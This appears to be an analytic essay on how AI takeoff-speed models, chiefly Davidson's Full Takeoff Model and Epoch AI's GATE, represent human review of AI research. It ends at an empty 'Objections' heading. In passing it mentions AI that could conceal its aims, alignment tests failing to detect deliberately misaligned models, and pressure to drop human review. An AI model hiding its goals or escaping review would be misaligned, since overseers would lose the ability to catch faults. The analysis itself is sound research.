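# Human review in quantitative models of AI takeoff speed

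## What takeoff models calculate and how human review could enter them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI moves from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Better AI would speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Economists and forecasters have since turned this idea into quantitative models. A takeoff model is a set of equations that uses estimates of today's inputs, such as chips, researchers and the efficiency of algorithms, to calculate how long takeoff would last.

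Human review here means people checking AI-produced research, code or models before anyone uses the work or starts the next step. For now, people still do some of this checking. They read code before it goes into a company's systems, question results, and decide whether a new model is fit to use. If AI becomes a hundred times faster and people do not, their review might limit the speed of the whole process. It might also shrink to a formality, or pass to other AI systems. A projected takeoff speed depends partly on which of these outcomes the modeler assumed, and this is not always easy to see from the equations.

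### What goes in and what comes out

Takeoff estimates use different start and end levels. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts the start at AI that "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and the end at 100%, with a median gap of 3.6 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a figure of 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the time from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The two figures may not reflect a disagreement about speed, since they cover different intervals.

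The models' inputs vary less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes compute-centric models as projections from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing power used for training. Davidson's model also includes capital, human labour and a level of automation, which rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

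A feedback loop connects a takeoff model's inputs to its answer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break it into two steps. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds still better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

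Chan and colleagues also list four frictions that slow progress: ideas get harder to find; experiments need computing power and training needs data; some tasks resist automation; and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Human checking of the AI's work isn't on the list, though it could fall under either of the last two. They mention checking later in the paper, among the measures governments might require, such as an outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally.

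### The research equation

Several of the recent models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. It belongs to a semi-endogenous growth model, one in which research drives progress but ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. Chan and colleagues write its simplest form like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the current level of software, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) covers what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect, in which twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a severe example, in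 which an exponent of 0.4 makes fifty times as many workers worth about as much as the original workers going five times faster. The other exponent, β (beta), covers the fishing-out effect, in which later ideas take more work to find than earlier ones.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if software doubles in quality while research effort stays constant, its growth rate falls by about half because the easier ideas have already been found. Researchers would need to raise their effort by about 65% to restore the earlier rate. In the simple equation, the returns to software research, r, equal λ divided by β, here about 1.39. Under steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

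Full automation is the point at which AI can do every task in the process, whether or not people still take part. The researchers in the equation are then software. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E doubles along with A, which is more than the 65% increase needed to keep the pace constant. Growth speeds up by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months, provided nothing else slows it. If r is below 1, progress slows down instead.

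The estimate of λ is somewhat doubtful. Ord gives 1 as its upper limit, whereas 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just too low for the acceleration to happen. A fit that held λ down would probably produce a different β too, so this calculation shows how thin the margin may be but does not correct the estimate of r. Ord's paper also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β and, with these values, also comes to 1.39.

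Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate doubt about the standard equation, in which every doubling of researchers brings the same proportional gain, however many there already are. Real research may not divide into enough useful tasks for that to hold.

Nothing in the equation refers to people. If human review affects the speed of progress, the equation can represent that effect only through the size of E, the exponents, or an added term.

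### Effective compute and substitution between inputs

Many models measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the efficiency of algorithms for the main training stage grows about threefold. A developer whose hardware and software both improved at those rates would have roughly ten times as much effective compute after a year. If it added no chips, better algorithms would still give it about three times as much. In a software intelligence explosion, algorithmic progress accelerates rapidly while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

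Research also mixes inputs that can't freely replace one another. AI researchers need experimental compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas, and during a partial automation they need human colleagues. Modellers often describe such mixtures with a CES production function, a formula that combines inputs with one constant setting for how easily one can replace another (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution). For AI labour X and human labour Z with equal weights, output is:

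Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The setting is ρ (rho). Start with one unit of each input, then raise AI labour to 100 and leave human labour alone.

| Setting ρ | How well AI replaces people | Output with 100 units of AI labour | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfectly | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | Easily | 30.3 | No ceiling |
| Close to 0 | Moderately | 10 | No ceiling |
| −1 | Poorly | 1.98 | 2 |

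In the bottom row, a hundredfold increase in AI labour almost doubles output, but no further increase would fully double it. Human labour has become a rate-limiting input, meaning it is so scarce that adding more of the other inputs barely raises output. Whether ρ is above or below zero therefore matters far more over a long takeoff than over the first few doublings.

### Amdahl's law

The same kind of ceiling appears in a simpler rule from computing. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, holds that the part of a process nobody speeds up caps the speed of the whole. To apply it to human review, define the review share h as the fraction of the human-only research time that is human review and does not get faster when AI improves. If AI makes everything else s times faster, then:

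overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, including ten days of review, so h is 0.1. If AI does the other work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.9 days, while the review still takes ten. The whole project then takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it 10 times faster.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report this effect at the company, which develops the Claude models. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review had become a new bottleneck. They don't say how much delay it caused. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote an Anthropic figure that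 seems closer to such an estimate, which is that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. But this doesn't measure time spent on review either, because the input may be an instruction or a choice of direction, and the engineer may be busy with other sessions in the meantime.

Whether review overlaps with other work matters because this form of Amdahl's law adds up the time taken by steps that follow one another. If the AI can start its next experiment while somebody checks the last one, review delays the work only when the reviewers fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that the more of the process a company has automated, the more speed it gains from automating the next piece, so the incentive to drop human review is greatest when review is the main thing holding progress back.

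### Three forms of human review

A single share h is a convenient summary, but people can slow research in ways that need different terms in a model.

Review may take a certain number of hours per unit of work. Ten reviewers with thirty hours a week each, who need two hours for a code change, can review 150 changes a week whether the AI writes 200 or 20,000. But the hours per unit are hard to estimate. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns against inferring them from the length of the AI's output, since a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to assess. More capable AI can help with checking, but it can also produce more interconnected material to check. The hours per unit will therefore probably change as AI improves, but it isn't obvious whether they will rise or fall.

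A fixed wait before each new model works differently. If a company must spend a month evaluating every new model before using it internally, the month doesn't lengthen when the AI does more work, and hiring extra evaluators may do little to shorten it. This kind of review belongs in what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He recalls a toy example by Ray Solomonoff in which AI doubles computing speed after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Any minimum generation time rules that out, because only finitely many trips around the loop then fit into a finite time, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

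Review can also use staff, money or computing power that would otherwise go into research. *Agreements Have a Clock* models safety research this way. A lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and it can slow down by cutting the capability research share or by pausing. Suppose review took a constant tenth of all research effort. E would then be 10% smaller at every level of A, and with λ at 1.40, progress at any given level would be about 14% slower. The value of r would not change, so a process that was going to accelerate would still accelerate.

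### Being able to do a task and being trusted with it

Most takeoff models that include human labour do not cover human review, because they hand a task over to AI once AI can do it. Human labour then limits progress only while some tasks remain beyond the AI. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected that past a certain threshold, human time as a constraint on progress "will drop out". Two others thought the hard part of producing research ideas was validation, or telling good ideas from bad, but that is also a limit on ability, which an AI with better judgement would remove.

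When people review an AI's work because they don't trust it, making the AI more capable doesn't remove the reason for review. An AI may be able to find the faults in a code change. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But an AI might also conceal its aims, or the reviewing AI might have the same flaws as the one that wrote the code, and greater ability could make these worries worse. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

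The literature already has terms for this gap. Cunningham and colleagues write in their table of definitions that "automatability does not imply automation", since slow diffusion or regulation could keep people employed in research that AI could do. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing over work, review and decisions, and they count the process as complete only when AI has both the capability and the authority to do all three without people. Takeoff models usually track capability rather than authority, which a company or a government grants.

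People won't necessarily keep reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' own reporting that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' activity for review, and that people at Anthropic look at about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. These figures concern monitoring for harmful or undesirable behaviour, so we can infer little from them about how long engineers spend reading code. But they do show that a company can leave most of the checking to machines even though, according to the same report, nobody yet has a reliable method for making the machines trustworthy. Review motivated by distrust lasts as long as somebody insists on it, so a modeller can't derive its end date from a capability curve and has to assume one.

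### Five treatments and their tests

Human review can appear in a takeoff model as a rate-limiting input, a cost, an optional step, part of another number, or not at all. A paper's wording is a poor guide to which of these applies, so identifying each treatment requires a test of the model's equations and the estimates behind them.

| Treatment | Test |
|---|---|
| Rate-limiting input | Hold human review fixed and let AI labour and computing power grow without limit. Progress levels off at a pace that the review sets. |
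| Cost | Hold the budget fixed and increase the review. Progress slows, and a larger budget makes up the loss. |
| Optional step | Find a setting or a decision that adds or removes the review. The model runs either way, and the review slows progress only in runs that include it. |
| Folded into another number | Find a parameter whose estimate already includes the time people spend checking, although review has no symbol of its own. Assuming more review means changing that parameter. |
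| Absent | Imagine that all human checking stopped. No equation, parameter or stated estimate would change. |

Human review is a cost if money, compute or AI labour can replace the missing reviewers, even at great expense, and a rate-limiting input if nothing can. This is the same distinction as in the CES table. A fixed wait is also rate-limiting if no amount of AI labour shortens it, because it caps the number of new models per year, although each model may still be a bigger improvement than the last.

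Human review is hardest to spot in a takeoff model when it is folded into another parameter. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. Because respondents were judging their total output, they presumably allowed for the hours they spent checking the AI's work. A modeller who uses the fourfold figure therefore includes human review at its March 2026 level and cannot vary it separately. If review takes up more of the working day as the AI gets faster, the figure will go out of date without any visible sign in the model.

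A scenario can also include human reviewers while the calculation of takeoff speed leaves them out. In the most advanced of the futures that Favaro and Clark describe, AI systems build their own successors while people move most of their effort into oversight, validation and verification. Yet the pace of progress depends entirely on computing power and the speed of finding new efficiencies, so human review doesn't slow it. A model along these lines would count as one in which review is absent.

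Some models will need two entries, one for the period before full automation and one for the period after it. The second entry depends on what happens to human hours in the equations once AI can do people's jobs. If the hours disappear at that point, the model had a limit on human labour, and any review it contained was there only because the AI was not yet good enough to do the checking itself.

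## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do a fair amount of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The report's main model, the Full Takeoff Model, combines Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which forecasts when training runs will be large enough to produce human-level AI, with economic models in which machines take over tasks one by one.

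The model has no separate term for human review. It represents people as workers, whose tasks might include checking the AI's work.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

The model's two milestones are AI that "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so the first 20% is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes to their software and workflows within a year if they made this a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving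 cars might account for 5%, while at 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

Davidson's model counts tasks rather than jobs, although the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. If AI writes a programmer's code and the programmer keeps the job in order to check it, the writing counts as automated and the checking as human work.

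### From training compute to automated tasks

The model ranks tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. Effective compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, adjusted to the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform 20% of tasks after a training run of 10^32 FLOP and all of them after 10^36. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap, and thinks anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold is plausible. The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, whereas a comparison of human brain sizes and IQ scores suggests that a hundredfold increase would be enough.

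How fast AI crosses the gap depends on the growth of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × dollars spent

In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three CES production functions drive this growth, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity, a catch-all for how efficiently the economy uses its inputs. More goods and services mean more money for chips. Hardware research makes each dollar buy more computing power, and software research gets more out of each chip. The next training run is then larger, AI can do more tasks, and its labour raises the output of all three functions in the next time step. The modeller sets the paths of human labour and total factor productivity in advance.

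For software, Davidson assumes returns of r = 1.25, not far from the 1.39 implied by the estimates of Chan and colleagues. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, he starts with the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, where efficiency grew at about 52% a year while spending on computer vision research grew at about 20%, giving an r of roughly 2.5. He then halves it because researchers get quicker feedback from a benchmark than from trying to build something new. The researchers behind these figures presumably spent some of their time reviewing each other's code and results, so the estimate of r already includes human review at whatever level was normal in the 2010s.

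The same document describes a shift in software research from a world in which research input equals human labour, L, to one in which it equals the effective compute running AI researchers, C. If we leave out experiments and give all tasks equal weight, the research input I while a fraction x of tasks is automated is:

I = [x·(C/x)^ρ + (1 − x)·(L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C/x is the AI labour on each automated task, and L/(1 − x) is the human labour on each remaining task. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, so AI replaces people fairly poorly and the remaining human tasks cap output. Automation multiplies research input by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks and AI at least matches their old output on the automated ones. The multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)³, however many AIs are running. With half the tasks automated, it is between two and eight.

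In the model, machines and equipment do some of the tasks in goods production and hardware research, and experimental compute plays the same role in software research. People or AI do the other tasks. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold.

### How investors respond

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, human labour in software research grows 25% a year instead of about 20%, and labour and equipment in hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%. Worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based the growth rates on loose precedents, such as American research spending after the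 Second World War, and calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

Growing at 25% a year, the software research workforce takes nearly three years to double, about as long as the whole takeoff in the median simulation. Hiring at this rate wouldn't let human checking keep up with AI labour.

### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson reached his headline result in stages.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
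|---|---|
| Simple estimate from human investment, with no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, still with no AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median simulation, with a smaller typical FLOP gap | About 4 years |
| Median simulation, allowing AI research to be easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

The final median takeoff length is 2.9 years, based on 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5. The median date for the end of takeoff is 2043. If both milestones refer to tasks in hardware and software research instead of the whole economy, the median takeoff length is 4.3 years.

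The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045 instead, and neither document explains the difference. The most likely cause is a change in the inputs between versions, because both figures define takeoff by the same two milestones and leave out simulations in which AGI arrives after 2100. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of a draft remarked that one feature of the model, which lets an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, was switched off, but the published report lists that feature among its reasons for an early AGI date. The last two rows of the table show that changing one assumption can move the median by a year.

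The drop from 12 years to five is more informative about human review. In the 12-year calculation, people keep investing and doing research, but AI contributes nothing to research or production. In the five-year calculation, AI contributes as soon as it can. With these inputs, human review that only delayed the use of AI's work could add at most about seven years, and only by blocking that work completely. Review that also delayed training runs could add more.

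### "Could automate" and "does automate"

Davidson lists two omissions among the model's limitations. It has no delay between developing an AI and using it, and none while workers move out of tasks that AI has taken over. He says the first omission makes AGI arrive too early in the model, because less capable systems would actually take longer to start speeding up research.

Davidson doesn't expect the lag to be long in AI research or chip production. Neither deals directly with customers, so they attract less regulation and less backlash from people who distrust AI. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* separates capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI could do, from impact takeoff, which concerns what it actually does. If AI systems pursue the goals people intend, he expects capabilities takeoff to take about three years. He expects impact takeoff,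 in which AI goes from actually performing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, to take about ten. Within AI research, he expects the two to match fairly closely. Anthropic's report of a bottleneck in human code review suggests that research inside a company has its own delays.

The model's results depend heavily on this expectation about AI research, because only AI that is in use contributes to the feedback loop. Slow adoption inside the companies that build AI would delay the next generation of models, but in hospitals or law firms it would hardly affect the date of AGI, except through the money available for chips.

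After looking at the simulations, Davidson lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for some of the delays missing from the model, including lags in using AI and moving workers, and tasks such as gathering data. The adjustment covers "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment" but excludes unusually large efforts to slow down out of concern about catastrophic risks, such as holding a system back for more than six months. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, to allow for a sudden jump in capability. The two changes nearly cancel out at the median, which stays at three years, but they raise the 80th percentile from 7.6 years to ten. He gave one figure for all the delays, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from testing, or how much of the testing is done by humans.

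Distrust of AI also affects the model less obviously, through its assumptions about which tasks AI can readily do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* says a task is more suitable for AI if an answer is easier to verify than to produce, which "allows us to trust AI outputs", or if a bad result does limited damage. Tasks without these features come later in the ranking, so AI needs more training compute to reach 100% and takeoff gets longer. But if an AI needs so much supervision that it isn't profitable to use, the task doesn't yet count as one it could readily do. That can delay the 20% milestone, which shortens takeoff by moving its start closer to its end. In both cases the model treats people's reluctance as a shortage of training compute, so it can't represent a company that wants a person to approve its code however capable the AI becomes.

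### One code change at 20%, 60% and 100%

Checking a proposed change to the code that trains a company's next model is a task in software research, where Davidson expects automation to happen sooner than in the wider economy. By the time AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it may have automated 40% of research tasks.

Where checking comes in the ranking is a guess. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists checking a maths proof as a cognitive task, alongside proofreading and writing code, but leaves open what automating 20%, 50% or 80% of software research would look like. The outside reviewer saw reasons for AI research to be automated early, including that software can sometimes verify code automatically. Changes to training code seem harder to check, since a fault may pass every test and show up only in the finished model. We therefore assume that checking such changes is among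 the last 40% of tasks to be automated. The multiples in the table compare each stage with the same workforce before any automation, and exclude experiments.

| Tasks automated | Who checks the change | Human labour per remaining task | Ceiling on research input | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A person | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | Human labour on the other 80% of tasks |
| 60% | A person | 2.5 times | 15.6 times | Human labour on the other 40% of tasks |
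| 100% | AI | No human tasks remain | None from human labour | Compute for experiments and for running AI |

Once AI has automated 20% of tasks, it does some of the routine work, and an engineer still reads the change. In the model, people who did the automated tasks move instantly to the remaining ones, so each remaining task, including reading the change, gets a quarter more human time.

At 60% automation, the engineer is still checking work, with two and a half times as many colleagues. AI may now be writing most of the code. With enough AI labour, research input could rise 15.6-fold while hours of checking rise only 2.5-fold, so each unit of research would get about a sixth as much checking as before. The CES formula allows this because more work on other tasks can partly make up for less checking. If the company kept the original amount of checking per unit of research, its research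 input could rise only 2.5-fold. Davidson describes his evidence on the strength of such bottlenecks as only weakly relevant, and none of it concerns review. If checking were among the first 60% of tasks to be automated, the engineer would already have moved to other tasks.

At 100%, AI checks the change. In the model, AI takes over a task when it is able to do it and there is enough compute to do it more cheaply than people, and by this stage that is true of every task. The company might still want the engineer's approval, but waiting for it would not change the model's results.

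The model therefore falls under two of the five classifications. Before full automation, it counts human review as part of two other quantities, the stock of human labour on tasks AI can't yet do and the returns to research. That labour is a rate-limiting input at any given level of automation, but the limit loosens as AI learns to do more tasks and disappears at full automation, after which the model includes no human review.

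None of the seven parameters that Davidson ranks as most important for takeoff speed measures review. The closest is the sixth, ρ, which describes how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research. Users can enter their own parameter values in the online version, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, so somebody who expected strict checking could make ρ more negative. But the change would apply to every human task, not just review, and it would stop slowing research once AI could do all the tasks, which is when review motivated by distrust might matter most.

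### The objection about delays

The outside reviewer objected to how the draft handled delays. Davidson had argued that practical difficulties in automating parts of jobs amount to a smaller FLOP gap. The reviewer accepted that both might shorten takeoff but doubted that they would produce the same kind of takeoff, because software progress can't run away towards infinity unless the delay between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero. Ord's minimum generation time rests on the same reasoning. The reviewer found it plausible that delays would shrink this way, but wanted Davidson either to argue for it or to put the delays into the model.

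The reviewer still thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and go much faster than in the report, because of new algorithmic tricks that the model can't represent.

Davidson partly addresses this in the published report. He writes that better AI may reduce the actual delay towards the necessary one, and repeats that he expects little delay in AI research, but the equations still contain no lag. He also does not mention review when he considers what might stop software progress from running away on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he starts from a probability of about 85% that it would run away, then lowers this to 70% because experiments need computing power, and to 65% because better algorithms may depend on ever more hardware.

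The objection is strongest just after full automation, when progress is fastest. Davidson expects AI to go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year "unless we purposefully slow down". In a rough calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would take four million human researcher-years, and 100 million AGIs would finish it in about a month. If the company then spent a month on a human evaluation of each new version before letting it do research, each evaluation would take as long as the first doubling and longer than any faster doubling that followed.

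## Epoch AI's GATE model of automation and growth

In Davidson's model, AI systems that can do research tasks work directly on building better AI. GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025, has a longer feedback loop that runs through the world economy. As AI takes over more work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates the amount of investment instead of taking it as given.

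GATE's equations have no term for human review or for researchers. In the model, spending drives research, so the projected speed of progress is surprisingly insensitive to how much checking people do.

### From investment to automation and back

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe a loop that we can break into four steps:

1. A planner divides each year's world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The spending on AI adds to the world's stock of effective compute.
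2. Part of this compute trains AI. The larger the training run, the more of the world's labour tasks AI can do. The share starts at about 10% and climbs to 100% over roughly the last millionfold increase in training compute, ending at about 10^36.5 FLOP.
3. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". They are perfect substitutes for people on automated tasks, while only people can do the other tasks. A CES function combines all the tasks into one labour input, with ρ at −0.65, so the human tasks hold back output.
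4. Labour and capital produce the next year's output, and the planner divides it up again.

The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who foresees how automation will go and chooses the spending that gives a typical household the best lifetime of consumption.

GATE models the whole world in one-year steps, without representing individual laboratories' researchers, experiments or new AI systems. It treats training as one continuous run throughout the simulation. Epoch AI admits in its documentation that this is false, but argues that it makes little difference because compute grows so fast that the newest additions make up most of the total. That seems reasonable for counting compute. But no AI model in the simulation is ever finished, so there is no point at which a company could hold one back for a month of evaluation.

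### Research runs on money

The equation for software research is:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research, in dollars. The exponent φ (phi) makes progress harder as ideas run out, λ (lambda) sets how much difference extra spending makes, and θ (theta) is a constant that fits the equation to today's pace. Hardware research has an equation of the same form. Progress in both also slows as it approaches a technical limit, which for software is 10,000 times today's efficiency.

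Erdil and colleagues chose total spending as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. The rest of the model has no researchers either. Everybody in the labour force works on tasks that produce ordinary output, and all the compute either trains AI or runs digital workers on the same tasks. The result is the same whether the research money pays for people, AI systems or equipment. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economist Seth Benzell compares this to buying "fancier beanbag chairs" for the research lab.

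In GATE, research can advance without anyone approving or checking anything. Spending takes effect at once, and AI takes over a task when there is enough compute and the benefits exceed the costs. In the model, an AI that could do a software researcher's whole job would speed up research only by making the world richer.

The estimates behind the equation do include people. Epoch AI sets initial spending on software research at $5 billion a year, equivalent to 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. The default λ of 0.14 multiplies an estimate of 0.4, loosely based on human work on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35 to account for rising prices. With that price factor, doubling the spending buys only about 27% more labour. Like Davidson's estimate of r, both the wage bill and λ presumably include human review at its usual level.

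Erdil and colleagues suggest lowering λ for anyone who thinks research depends more heavily on people. This is a poor way to represent extra review, though it is the most obvious one. With λ at 0.14, ten times the spending makes software improve 38% faster from any given level. At 0.0625, the lowest value they list, the gain is 15%. But a thousandfold increase in spending would still bring a gain of 54%, and extra money would keep helping until software neared its technical limit. If research had to wait for a fixed number of reviewers, extra money would stop helping far sooner.

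Even at the default setting, spending has a weak effect on software progress. To make software improve ten times faster than it does at the start, the world would have to raise spending from $5 billion to about $70 quadrillion a year, more than 600 times its total output. This is largely why GATE has no software intelligence explosion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000%.

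The returns to software research are also unclear. Epoch AI defines them as λ/φ and gives 1.25, the same value as Davidson's. But Erdil and colleagues list φ at 0.32, which with λ at 0.14 gives 0.44. They seem to have calculated φ from the λ of 0.4 for labour, before adjusting for prices. If so, 1.25 describes the returns to labour, and the returns to money are much lower.

### Projected growth

With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho think the 2027 figure is extremely unlikely to be right. They are also puzzled that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output.

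In its launch post, also called *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative picture rather than as precise predictions. The documentation also warns that GATE will probably predict poorly "close to and after full automation". In the model, training compute mainly serves to automate more tasks, so the planner stops training AI once it can do them all, whereas a real developer would presumably continue. The period around full automation is also when human review could matter most.

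### Could GATE's frictions stand in for review?

GATE does contain things that slow growth down. Some are always present, and three are add-ons that are off by default.

The main permanent friction is the extra cost of expanding quickly. With the default settings, adding 10% to the world's stock of chips in a year costs about a third more than the chips' normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital costs only 1.5 times the normal price. These extra costs might represent safety inspections of new data centres, but they don't apply to research spending, so they can't represent people checking research. Potlogea and Ho don't report what growth would be without these costs.

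The add-on closest to human review is the R&D wedge. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less than would be best for society. The wedge imitates this by dividing research spending by a constant when the planner weighs its benefits. In the paper's account of how the model is solved, the planner underestimates the benefits but the research is as productive as before. According to the documentation, however, the wedge makes the research itself less productive.

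In the second version, the wedge has the same effect as review that takes a constant share of the research budget. If review took a tenth of the budget, software would improve only 1.5% more slowly from any given level, compared with 14% in the equation of Chan and colleagues, because λ is much lower here. A wedge of 10, equivalent to spending nine-tenths of the budget on review, would slow software improvement by 28%. Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of this size and found that it barely changed the initial investment in AI.

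Investor uncertainty, another add-on, makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner initially believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together with the wedge, this cuts initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Investor uncertainty is a poor substitute for review motivated by distrust, because the planner doubts AI's ability and stops doubting it once AI passes 30%.

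The same add-on has a more useful setting that permanently limits AI to, say, 80% of tasks. We could treat the other 20% as work that society reserves for people, including review. The labour input could then rise at most about 60-fold, however many digital workers there were. But this would represent review only in the economy at large. Research would still need nobody's approval, and would slow only because there was less money to spend on it.

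With the last add-on, workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force. Normally they move at once to the remaining tasks, which might include checking the AI's work. When AI can do half of all tasks, the labour input can rise at most 5.8-fold if these workers move to other tasks and 2.9-fold if they leave. The add-on is similar to a company being unable to turn its programmers into reviewers, but again it affects the production of ordinary goods and services. It makes no difference at full automation.

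With all three add-ons enabled, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho don't give growth figures for each add-on separately, but the combined result suggests that GATE's frictions mostly delay the acceleration. Once AI can do every task, the wedge is the only friction that still applies to research, and its effect is weak.

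### Objections

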